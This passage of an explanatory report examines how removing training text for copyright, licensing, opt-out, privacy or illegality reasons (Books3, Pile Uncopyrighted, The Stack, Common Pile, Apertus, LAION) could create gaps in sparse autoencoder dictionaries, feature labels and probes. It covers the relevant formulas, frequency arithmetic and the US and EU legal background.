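# How removing text for legal reasons affects what interpretability and safety tools can detect in language models

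## Where does training text enter a model and the tools that inspect it?

Legal filtering removes text such as books, subtitles, code and web pages from a language model's training data because of copyright, licence terms, opt-outs, privacy law or a ban on possessing the material. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, often build their tools from the same filtered collections. Some of these tools are used for safety, for example to check whether a model's internal state carries signs of deception or of knowledge about weapons. Removing text could leave gaps in what the tools detect. The size of those gaps is uncertain because no published experiment appears to have removed a legally contested collection and measured the effect on a tool. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

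Some published studies inspect a model with tools that were trained on a different version of its training text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a collection of text called the Pile in 2020 and trained a family of small open models, Pythia, on it. One of the Pile's 22 parts is Books3, which holds many novels and makes up 12.07% of the whole by weight. The Hugging Face user monology later published a copy, *Pile Uncopyrighted*, that leaves out Books3 and four other parts on copyright grounds. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, inspected Pythia-70M with dictionaries trained on that copy. A dictionary here is a long list of directions inside the model, each of which ideally stands for one concept. These dictionaries were therefore trained without the novels that helped to train the model. Li was studying what happens to other features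 when a researcher alters one, and gives the choice of corpus in an appendix. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has the same mismatch for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.

### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to improve the predictions. Nobody labels concepts during this process. If the model develops an internal representation of flirtation or medieval Europe, it does so because that representation helped predict text.

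The finished model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for that token, called the activation. In Pythia-70M, this vector has 512 entries. Reading the entries one at a time is mostly useless because a single entry tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from two hypotheses about how models represent concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation that extends further in that direction represents the concept more strongly. The superposition hypothesis is that a model can represent more concepts than its activation vector has entries. It can do this by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, since a 512-dimensional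 space has room for far more of these than the 512 that can be at exact right angles to one another.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a list of such directions from a model's activations. A researcher collects these activations at one layer by running the finished model over a body of text, called the dictionary corpus. The model's weights do not change. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes this procedure with the Pile as the corpus. Its dictionaries needed 5 to 50 million activations and less than an hour on one graphics card. Li used about 200 million activations.

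Write $\mathbf{x}$ for one activation and suppose the SAE has $F$ features. In the version that Templeton and colleagues use, the encoder computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The product measures how far the activation points along the feature's encoder direction, the bias $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ sets a threshold, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero, which leaves the feature off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions of the features that are on, each in proportion to its strength:

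$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[ R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{x}) \right], \qquad R(\mathbf{x}) = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2, \qquad S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

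The first term, $R$, is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second, $S$, is a penalty on every active feature, weighted by $\lambda$, that pushes the SAE to explain each activation with few features. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, without turning off any features. Li's SAEs replace the penalty with the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest positive strengths and sets the rest to zero, with $k = 32$ out of 16,384 features. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, has about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token.

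The part of the loss relevant to legal filtering is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$, which averages only over activations from the dictionary corpus. A passage outside that corpus adds nothing to the loss, so training does not reward a feature whose concept appears only in such passages.

### Labels and probes

An SAE produces numbered directions, called features, without names. To name a feature, a researcher searches a body of text, the labelling corpus, for the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. Templeton and colleagues ranked the top 20 passages for each feature. Feature 31,164,353 of their largest SAE responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

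Language models usually write the feature labels because there are millions of features, too many to label by hand. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), one model receives the passages that most strongly activate a feature, plus a sample of passages that activate it less, and writes a description. A judge model then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages, ten of them random, and predicts which ones activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions. The passages come from only 2 million tokens of the Pile, split into 128-token pieces. A concept that occurs once per million tokens would appear in about two passages, and a concept whose main source has been removed might not appear at all.

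To train a probe, a researcher first chooses a concept, then collects texts with and without it, runs them through the model and fits a simple classifier to the activations. Karvonen and colleagues use 4,000 training examples per task, for concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a document. Peng and colleagues note that a probe needs a known concept as its input, whereas a dictionary outputs previously unknown concepts. For known concepts, the dictionary has no advantage. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. They suggest that one reason is that a reconstruction loses some of the original information.

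A probe may therefore detect a concept that the dictionary has no feature for, as long as the model represents the concept and somebody can lawfully hold examples of it. But a researcher has to think of the concept before building the probe, and the main reason to train a dictionary is to find concepts nobody thought of.

### Four places, four faults

Text therefore matters at three points in building and inspecting a model, and at a fourth when someone outside the developer wants to know where a behaviour came from.

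| Text | Use | Fault after a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Developers train the model on it | The model lacks the concept |
| Dictionary corpus | Researchers run it through the finished model to train an SAE | The dictionary lacks a feature |
| Labelling corpus | Researchers search it for passages that activate a feature | The feature gets a wrong label, or none |
| Searchable copy of the training text | Outside auditors look there for the source of a behaviour | The auditor cannot find the source |

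The first fault limits tools the most, since no tool can read out a concept that the model never formed. It also requires the most to go wrong, because a model trained on no novels can still learn a good deal about them from reviews, encyclopedias and fan forums.

The second fault is that the model has the knowledge but a reader of the dictionary can't see it. The clearest example doesn't involve removed text. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. They note that a concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of broader ones, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone who searches the labels for the concept by name still won't find it.

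The usual quality checks would probably not reveal such a gap. Li's dictionaries leave about 11% and 16% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the two layers, close to the 12.5% and 14.8% left by public dictionaries for the same layers. Li took those measurements on held-out text from the same filtered copy of the Pile, so they don't measure how well the dictionaries reconstruct activations from the missing novels. The dictionaries may reconstruct them well, but checking would require running the novels through the model and measuring the reconstruction error.

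A better test would keep the model fixed and change only the text used to train the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a design of this kind on models that turn a whole passage into a single vector. It sorts its datasets by whether they include Wikipedia text and trains separate dictionaries on the two groups. This does not test legal filtering, because Wikipedia is openly licensed, but the same design would work with Books3.

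Without such a separation, the first two faults are hard to tell apart. Templeton and colleagues found that concepts that are rare in text tend to lack features, and they note that they trained their dictionaries on a mixture very similar to the model's pretraining data. The rarity could have affected the model, the dictionary or both. A developer who trains both the model and the dictionary on the same filtered corpus creates the same ambiguity.

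Researchers noticed the third fault before they began training SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took one neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked up the sentences that activated it most in several corpora. In questions from Quora, the neuron seemed to respond to the meaning of song titles. In Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that open with a date. In BookCorpus, a collection of online novels, the top sentences had characters pulling things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. If a copyright complaint had removed the novels beforehand, the researchers would have missed the third pattern, and the first two would have looked just as convincing.

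The novels do not necessarily reveal the neuron's true meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the exercise with random directions and found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this result as a warning that a description can reflect regularities in the passages even when the direction is arbitrary.

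SAE features have a similar problem, because their labels depend on the corpus used to produce them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the same Pythia-160M features from four corpora. The model labeled feature 3070 as descriptions of products, services or technical processes on the Pile, as promotional text for businesses on the web corpus C4, as "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, and as assembly-language comments on a corpus of code. On a scoring method that correlates the activations a label predicts with the real ones, the feature scored 0.81 on the Pile and 0.44 on Wikipedia. Some features get no label because no passage in the corpus activates them. Of the sampled features, 258 had at least one activating passage on the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia.

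How much of this comes from the corpus is less clear than the examples suggest. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new random passages from the same corpus, the ten best-scoring features changed about as much as chance would predict on three of their four scoring methods, so some of the disagreement between corpora must come from random sampling. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a more reassuring result from a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A significant portion of the features were less active on the web corpus RedPajama v2 than on the Pile, but those that did activate were about as easy to explain. This suggests that changing the labelling corpus is more likely to keep a feature from activating than to make its label worse, though a label that is easy to write can still be too narrow.

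The fourth fault is in the text an auditor searches, not in the model or the dictionary. Suppose Pythia reproduces a sentence from a novel in Books3, and an auditor searches Pile Uncopyrighted for it. The search finds nothing, just as it would if the sentence were new. An auditor who doesn't know that Books3 was removed will probably conclude that the sentence wasn't in the training data.

### Legal, quality and safety filtering

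Developers also remove text for non-legal reasons. Quality filtering removes spam, duplicates and garbled pages because they make the model worse. Safety filtering removes dangerous content, such as instructions for making weapons, so that the model does not learn it. Developers can also filter for legal reasons by selecting which text to include, as in EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, an 8-terabyte successor to the Pile that contains only openly licensed and public domain text.

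The motive makes no difference to the arithmetic. Suppose a removal takes away a share $q$ of all the tokens in a corpus and a share $p$ of a concept's mentions. The concept's frequency per token afterwards, divided by its frequency before, is the retention ratio:

$$r = \frac{1 - p}{1 - q}$$

If a quarter of the corpus is removed, a concept with half its mentions in that quarter falls to two thirds of its former frequency per token, while a concept with no mentions there becomes a third more frequent. Neither $p$ nor $q$ depends on whether the text was removed because of a lawsuit or by a spam filter.

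The motive for removing text affects which text is chosen. Safety filters select documents by subject, so they target particular concepts. Copyright removals usually select by owner or source and take out whole collections, including both harmless and harmful passages. The concepts that become rare are whichever ones were concentrated in those collections. An experiment on quality or safety filtering is still good evidence about legal filtering if the text it removed was similarly concentrated, and weaker evidence if not.

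## Which texts have been removed, and on what legal grounds?

### Copyright: Books3 and its aftermath

The best-documented removal, that of the Books3 dataset, began with a complaint about some 150 books. Books3 came from Bibliotik, a private website whose members share pirated copies. The developer Shawn Presser converted the books to plain text and put them online in 2020 so that small projects could train on the kind of data OpenAI already had. Gizmodo gives the total as 196,640 books. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues describe Books3 as a mix of fiction and nonfiction, which they included in their own dataset because books are useful for research on long contexts and for coherent storytelling.

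In 2023 Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, sent a takedown notice to The Eye, the website that hosted the file. The notice relied on the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects a host from damages over material its users upload if it promptly removes the material when a rights holder complains. According to Gizmodo, Rights Alliance had found around 150 titles by its member publishers in Books3, fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 191,000 titles that Quartz reports. The Eye took down the whole collection. Quartz dates the takedown to July 2023 and notes that copies had already spread. Presser soon posted two new download links.

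The Books3 takedown reduced the text that careful researchers could download afterwards, for example to train a dictionary. It did not change existing models, because EleutherAI's Pythia models and Meta's first Llama models had already been trained on the books.

Pile Uncopyrighted goes much further than the takedown. In its description, monology presents the copy as a response to authors who had demanded that language models stop using their works. The composition table that Gao and colleagues published gives the sizes and training weights of the five parts that monology left out:

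| Part removed | Contents | Size (GiB) | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | Published books from Bibliotik | 100.96 | 12.07% |
| OpenWebText2 | Web pages linked from popular Reddit posts | 62.77 | 10.01% |
| OpenSubtitles | Film and television subtitles | 12.98 | 1.55% |
| BookCorpus2 | Books by unpublished authors | 6.30 | 0.75% |
| YoutubeSubtitles | Captions that people wrote for videos | 3.73 | 0.60% |
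| Total | | 186.74 | 24.98% |

The five parts make up 22.6% of the Pile's 825.18 GiB but almost exactly a quarter of its training weight, because the Pile repeats some parts within a single pass. In that pass, a model trains on OpenWebText2 twice and Books3 one and a half times, but on Pile-CC, the large collection of general web text, only once. In the formula for the retention ratio, $q$ is therefore about 0.25, so a concept becomes rarer per token only if more than a quarter of its mentions were in these five parts.

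After the removals, book collections fall from 15.0% of the Pile's training weight to 2.9%. Only one of the three collections remains, Project Gutenberg, and it contains only books from before 1919.

Pile Uncopyrighted still contains copyrighted text, although it is described as a copy of the Pile "with all copyrighted content removed". Gao and colleagues had assessed whether each part of the Pile was publicly available, whether its use complied with the host's terms of service, and whether its authors had consented. monology dropped the five parts that met only one of these criteria. Pile-CC stayed because it met the first two, but it consists of web pages, most of which are under copyright even when they are free to read. Removing the five parts raised Pile-CC's share of the training weight from 18.1% to 24.1%.

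Pile Uncopyrighted still contains other texts that would fail a stricter test. It includes comments from the technology forum Hacker News, which EleutherAI later left out of the Common Pile because they have no open licence. It also includes full papers from a preprint server where authors choose among several licences, some of them restrictive.

The method probably removes too much as well. YouTube lets people upload videos under an open licence, so some of the discarded captions may have been free to use. Gao and colleagues had no records showing which individual texts were under copyright, and had warned that excluding whole parts is "a heuristic rather than a precise determination".

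### Licences: admitting text only with permission

Pile Uncopyrighted is the Pile with its most legally doubtful parts removed. Other collections include a document only if its licence allows reuse, which usually excludes far more text.

The best-known example for code is The Stack, a dataset first released in 2022 by BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow. It includes code under permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any reuse as long as the user keeps the copyright notice. It excludes code under copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. This excludes the Linux kernel, for example, even though anyone may read and modify its code.

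Deciding which code is licensed openly enough to keep is partly a matter of judgement. The first version of The Stack counted three weaker copyleft licences as permissive. The next version dropped those three and extended the list of accepted licences to 193. The Stack v2, released in 2024, also includes files for which BigCode's software found no licence. An author who attaches no licence to code normally keeps all rights in it, so these files are not openly licensed. When EleutherAI took code from The Stack v2, it kept only the openly licensed part.

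BigCode also lets programmers withdraw code that passes the licence test. Programmers can use an online tool to check which of their GitHub repositories are in The Stack, and ask BigCode to leave them out of later releases. The terms of use require anyone who downloaded an earlier release to switch to the newest one. Withdrawing code doesn't change models already trained on it, so a later release of The Stack may lack code that an earlier model learned from.

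The Common Pile applies the licence test to every kind of text. EleutherAI and its partners collected the dataset from 30 sources, mostly in late 2024. They accept any licence that meets the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition, which requires that anyone be free to use, modify and share a work for any purpose. The definition covers Creative Commons licences that require only credit, or credit and sharing on the same terms, but excludes licences that forbid commercial use or modified versions.

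Applying that rule took a different procedure for each source:

- **Books.** The main route is expired copyright. The project used books published in the United States before 1929, along with some openly licensed textbooks and academic books. EleutherAI counts almost 300,000 public domain books from the Library of Congress and the Internet Archive.
- **Research papers.** The project admits the full text of a preprint only if its author chose an open licence. It admits all the abstracts, because the server releases those without restrictions.
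- **Video.** The team picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million openly licensed videos, with over 470,000 hours of content.
- **Web pages.** A program searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages with a Creative Commons mark. Many of the matches were wrong, because a page might carry the mark only for a photograph. The team therefore checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where everything was openly licensed.

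The main difficulty is what EleutherAI calls licence laundering, where someone reposts a work they don't own under an open licence. To limit this, the project accepts a source only where it is confident that the licence came from the copyright holder. It rejected a collection of YouTube transcripts for this reason. Some protected text probably remains, for instance where a government report quotes a recent book.

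A small change in which licences a corpus accepts can greatly change its contents. KL3M, another openly licensed corpus, rejects the Creative Commons licence that requires sharing on the same terms. Wikipedia and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange both use that licence. According to EleutherAI, KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents and holds 3 terabytes, against 7.6 for the Common Pile. Both corpora are large enough to train a model, and EleutherAI trained two, called Comma, on the Common Pile. But a researcher who used KL3M to train a dictionary would show the model almost nothing except official prose.

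### Opt-outs: websites that refuse crawlers

A website can use a plain text file called robots.txt to ask automated programs, known as crawlers, to stay away. The file lists crawlers by name and gives the addresses each should not visit. It doesn't block anything, so it works only if the crawler's operator obeys it. The standard format also gives the website's owner no way to allow search engines to use a page while refusing AI developers, except by naming separate crawlers for the two purposes.

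Many website owners began to restrict crawling in mid-2023, when OpenAI published the name of its crawler. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers who audit AI training data, measured the change in a 2024 study, *Consent in Crisis*. The study covered the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 websites that supply text to widely used corpora, including the web corpus C4. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions covered about 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

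These figures describe what owners asked for, not what developers deleted. The opt-outs did not shrink C4, because Google built it from a 2019 crawl. An opt-out normally applies only to later crawls, so older copies of a page remain in the archives and in every corpus made from them.

The difference between 5% and 28% matters for predicting blind spots because removals fall mainly on large, regularly updated sites. News publishers are especially likely to refuse crawlers, so a corpus that honours the requests will lose professional journalism faster than it loses small blogs and shops. Removing 5% of the text at random would instead leave the relative frequency of nearly every concept unchanged.

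A group of Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre applied the requests retroactively when they built Apertus, a family of open models released in 2025. They collected the robots.txt files that websites had in January 2025. If a site refused AI crawlers then, they removed its pages from all the older crawls in their corpus as well, including pages that a crawler had saved years before the site objected. They estimate that this removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

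Apertus is unusually useful for this report's question because the removal follows a written rule and the underlying crawls are public. Someone could in principle reconstruct the missing 8% and compare how a model handles text from the sites that opted out and text from other sites. The Swiss team did not set out to test interpretability tools, however, and it combined the opt-outs with other steps, including filters for toxic and personal content.

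### Privacy and illegal material

Removals for privacy often take out only a few characters and leave the rest of the document in place. The Apertus developers searched their corpus for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced each with a neutral marker. BigCode did something similar with the training code for its StarCoder model, and also searched for names, passwords and access keys.

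Such replacements barely change how often most topics occur, but they change what a model can learn about the format of personal data. If every email address is replaced with the same marker, the training text shows where addresses belong but contains few real ones. The model might then represent the marker well and a leaked address poorly. No published experiment appears to have tested this in a dictionary.

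Filtering for copyright does not protect privacy. Pile Uncopyrighted retains all of the Pile's Enron emails, which the US government collected during a criminal investigation. Gao and colleagues note that the people who wrote the emails had no chance to consent. The emails make up 0.14% of the Pile's training weight.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data even when it is publicly visible, and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have it erased. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on models developed with unlawfully processed personal data. The Board said that a regulator could order the developer to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. Regulators must keep their orders proportionate, but the power to have a model erased makes privacy law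 potentially more severe than copyright law.

Developers have the least choice about removing child sexual abuse material, since merely possessing it is a crime in most countries. The clearest case is LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to web images with their captions, which the German non-profit LAION published and developers used mainly to train image generators. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 suspected links to such material, about a thousand of which they had confirmed with outside help. LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, using lists of links and digital fingerprints of known images supplied by child protection organisations.

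The cleaning removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.5 million. LAION also published a second version without most other sexual content. That content was largely legal, so removing it counts as safety filtering in this report, although the same incident prompted both removals.

The ban on keeping the links matters more than their number. A researcher can buy some novels to test whether the loss of Books3 has damaged a tool. To test whether the loss of illegal images or text has done the same, the researcher would generally need special legal authority to obtain examples, or would have to rely on organisations that have it.

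### What do US courts require?

Most US disputes depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. By late 2026, their rulings had differed depending on how the text was obtained and used.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had collected for its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that, under the ruling, Anthropic could lawfully scan physical books and train on the scans, but not download pirated copies. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company had saved more than 7 million pirated books in a central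 library, not all of them meant for training.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on damages, and another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately.

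This settlement requires Anthropic to pay and to destroy files, but its terms do not require Anthropic to retrain or delete a model. Under the terms in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), published by one of the authors' law firms, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries and all copies made from them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment. News reports, including ABC News's, describe the pirated books as training material for Claude, but Anthropic certified in the agreement that it had not used files from those two libraries in any commercial model. If so, destroying the files does not remove anything Claude learned. The payment does not include a licence for future training.

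On June 25, 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour. He found, on narrow grounds, that training Llama on thirteen authors' books was fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he considered the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had presented no evidence of it. Other authors with better evidence might win. The ruling does not require Meta to remove any text or pay the authors. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports that one part of the case remains open, because Meta may have uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them through BitTorrent. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have also asked for permission to appeal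 the fair-use decision.

The first appellate ruling reached the opposite result, on quite different facts. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for court opinions that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit held on September 29, 2026 that this was not fair use, because ROSS aimed to compete directly and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The trial judge had found that ROSS infringed 2,243 headnotes.

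The opinion stresses that ROSS's system retrieved existing passages and generated no new text, so the decision offers limited guidance on language models. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in the generative AI cases almost immediately. The appeal concerned liability, and the court did not order ROSS to remove anything. The authors' case against OpenAI and Microsoft is a larger test, and the judge has yet to decide it. Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reports that the parties finished their written arguments on fair use in November 2026.

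So far, US copyright law has forced developers to pay for pirated books and delete the files, but not to remove books from a trained model. Under Alsup's ruling, a company with enough money can lawfully put the books back into its training data by buying printed copies and scanning them. The ruling doesn't permit anyone to publish the scans, so a research group that wants to release its corpus can't do the same. Presser had complained in 2023 that without Books3 only billion-dollar companies would have access to such books.

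EleutherAI wrote in 2025 that dozens of lawsuits had not meaningfully changed where developers get their data, though they had made companies far more secretive about it. If that is still true, legal filtering has removed more from public corpora than from the training data of the leading commercial models. Gaps are therefore more likely in feature dictionaries trained on public corpora than in the models themselves.

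### What does the European Union require?

EU law relies more on leaving text out in advance. The 2019 Copyright Directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, or computer analysis. Rights holders can opt out by reserving this use of their work, and for online material the reservation must be machine-readable. A separate exception covers research organisations that mine text for scientific purposes, and rights holders can't override it.

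The AI Act builds on the directive by requiring companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. It covers openly released models too. The Act separately requires a public summary of the training data. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

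A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the duty more specific. Companies that sign it commit to obey robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, and not to crawl websites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent copyright infringers.

These rules do require removal, or at least exclusion, because a developer that finds a valid reservation must leave the text out or get a licence. They apply mainly to new crawls. The code's commitments cover how companies crawl the web and don't include going back through old crawls, which the Apertus developers did.

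The exception for scientific research may matter more for interpretability than for training commercial models. To train a dictionary, a researcher must copy text and run it through a model, which probably counts as text and data mining. If so, a European university with lawful access to recent novels could train a dictionary on them even if the publishers had reserved their rights. A company doing the same work commercially would have to respect the reservation.

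## Which concepts become rarer when those texts go?

The earlier formula for the retention ratio requires the share of a concept's mentions that a removal takes away, which researchers rarely report. How often a word or topic occurs inside one collection and how often it occurs elsewhere are easier to measure, so a version that uses those two rates is more useful.

Suppose the removed text makes up a share $q$ of the corpus. A concept occurs at rate $a$ per token in the removed text and at rate $b$ in the rest. Before the removal, its overall rate is the weighted average $qa + (1-q)b$. Afterwards only the rest remains, so the rate is $b$. Dividing the new rate by the old one gives

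$$r = \frac{b}{qa + (1-q)b} = \frac{1}{1 + q\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right)}$$

The form on the right depends on only two numbers, the size of the removal and the concentration $a/b$. Pile Uncopyrighted leaves out about a quarter of the Pile, and $q = 0.25$ gives these values:

| Rate in the removed text, relative to the rest ($a/b$) | Share of mentions removed | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.33 |
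| 1 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 77% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.04 |

A concept becomes much rarer only if it is heavily concentrated in the removed text. A concept that is ten times as common there as in the remaining text keeps nearly a third of its frequency, and one that is 37 times as common keeps a tenth. No concept's frequency rises by more than a third. When less text is removed, the same concentration causes a smaller loss. The opt-outs that the Apertus developers applied removed about 8% of their English text. At that size, a concept that is ten times as common in the removed text keeps 58% of its frequency, and one that is a hundred times as common keeps 11%.

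For a dictionary, a concept's frequency per token matters because researchers train on a fixed number of activations, regardless of corpus size. Li's 200 million activations would include about 200 mentions of a concept that occurs once per million tokens. After the removal, the same number of activations would include about 62 mentions if the concept had been ten times as common in the removed text as in the rest, and about 8 if it had been a hundred times as common. For a model that makes one pass over the shortened corpus, the total number of mentions also matters. An evenly spread concept loses a quarter of its mentions, although its frequency per token doesn't change.

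The quarter is measured in bytes. Gao and colleagues also list the number of tokens per byte for each part of the Pile. By those figures, the five removed parts hold about 22% of the tokens, because ordinary prose needs fewer tokens per byte than code or formulas do. Using 22% instead of a quarter raises the ratio for a tenfold concentration from 0.31 to 0.34, too small a difference to matter here.

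### What have researchers counted?

For kinds of text, as opposed to concepts, the ratio follows directly from the Pile's training weights:

| Kind of text | Share of the Pile | Share of Pile Uncopyrighted | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All whole books | 15.0% | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| Whole books outside Project Gutenberg | 12.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Film, television and video subtitles | 2.2% | 0% | 0 |
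| General web pages | 28.1% | 24.1% | 0.86 |
| Code from GitHub | 7.6% | 10.1% | 1.33 |
| US court opinions | 6.1% | 8.2% | 1.33 |

Concepts found on general web pages lose little coverage, even though OpenWebText2 accounts for 40% of the removed weight, because Pile-CC is a close substitute. EleutherAI filtered Pile-CC with a classifier trained to favour pages resembling OpenWebText2. Any concepts that have disappeared from Pile Uncopyrighted were probably in the books and subtitles.

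Researchers know little about what those books contain. Genre counts exist for BookCorpus2, but apparently not for Books3, which has sixteen times its weight in the Pile. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) audits the original BookCorpus and compares it with BookCorpus2, the later version that EleutherAI put in the Pile. Both consist of free, self-published ebooks from Smashwords. Romance makes up 26.1% of the original and 18.0% of BookCorpus2, fantasy 13.6% and 17.2%, and science fiction 7.5% and 13.3%. A book can count under several genres. The original also has 600 books labelled as vampire fiction and BookCorpus2 has none, probably because the site changed its categories.

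Bandy and Vincent also found that the 11,038 books in the original included only 7,185 different ones, with six books appearing five times each. Repeated copies raise a concept's frequency without adding new examples of it, so a raw count can overstate how much variety a removal takes away.

Removing Books3 removes scholarship and reference works as well as novels. Gao and colleagues don't give the proportions of fiction and nonfiction in Books3, but the two random excerpts they print from it are both nonfiction. One discusses the philosopher Alain Badiou's view of poetry, and the other describes a drumming group from Japan's burakumin minority. Two excerpts are too few to establish the proportions. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) also found that the longest document in the Pile is a nonfiction work from Books3, an encyclopedia of the social and behavioural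 sciences that is 28 million tokens long.

Elazar and colleagues built a tool that searches and counts text at very large scale, and ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora, including the Pile, C4 and The Stack. They measured duplicates, web domains, toxic language and personal data, among other things, but did not sort text by genre or legal status. Researchers could still use the tool to find the missing rates, $a$ and $b$, by counting a phrase inside and outside the five removed parts of the Pile, since each document is labeled with the part it came from. Nobody appears to have published such counts.

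Gao and colleagues compared the subject matter of the Pile's parts by fitting topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, with 16 topics for each part. They tested how well the topics from Pile-CC, which is web text, predicted the words in the other parts. The fit was especially poor for GitHub, philosophy papers and the proceedings of the European Parliament, all of which remain in Pile Uncopyrighted. They concluded that programming, logic, physics and law were largely absent from Pile-CC. The method is much less informative about novels. The topics for Books3 are nearly indistinguishable lists of words such as "said", "like", "time" and "man", because the words novels share are ordinary ones.

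### A worked case from C4

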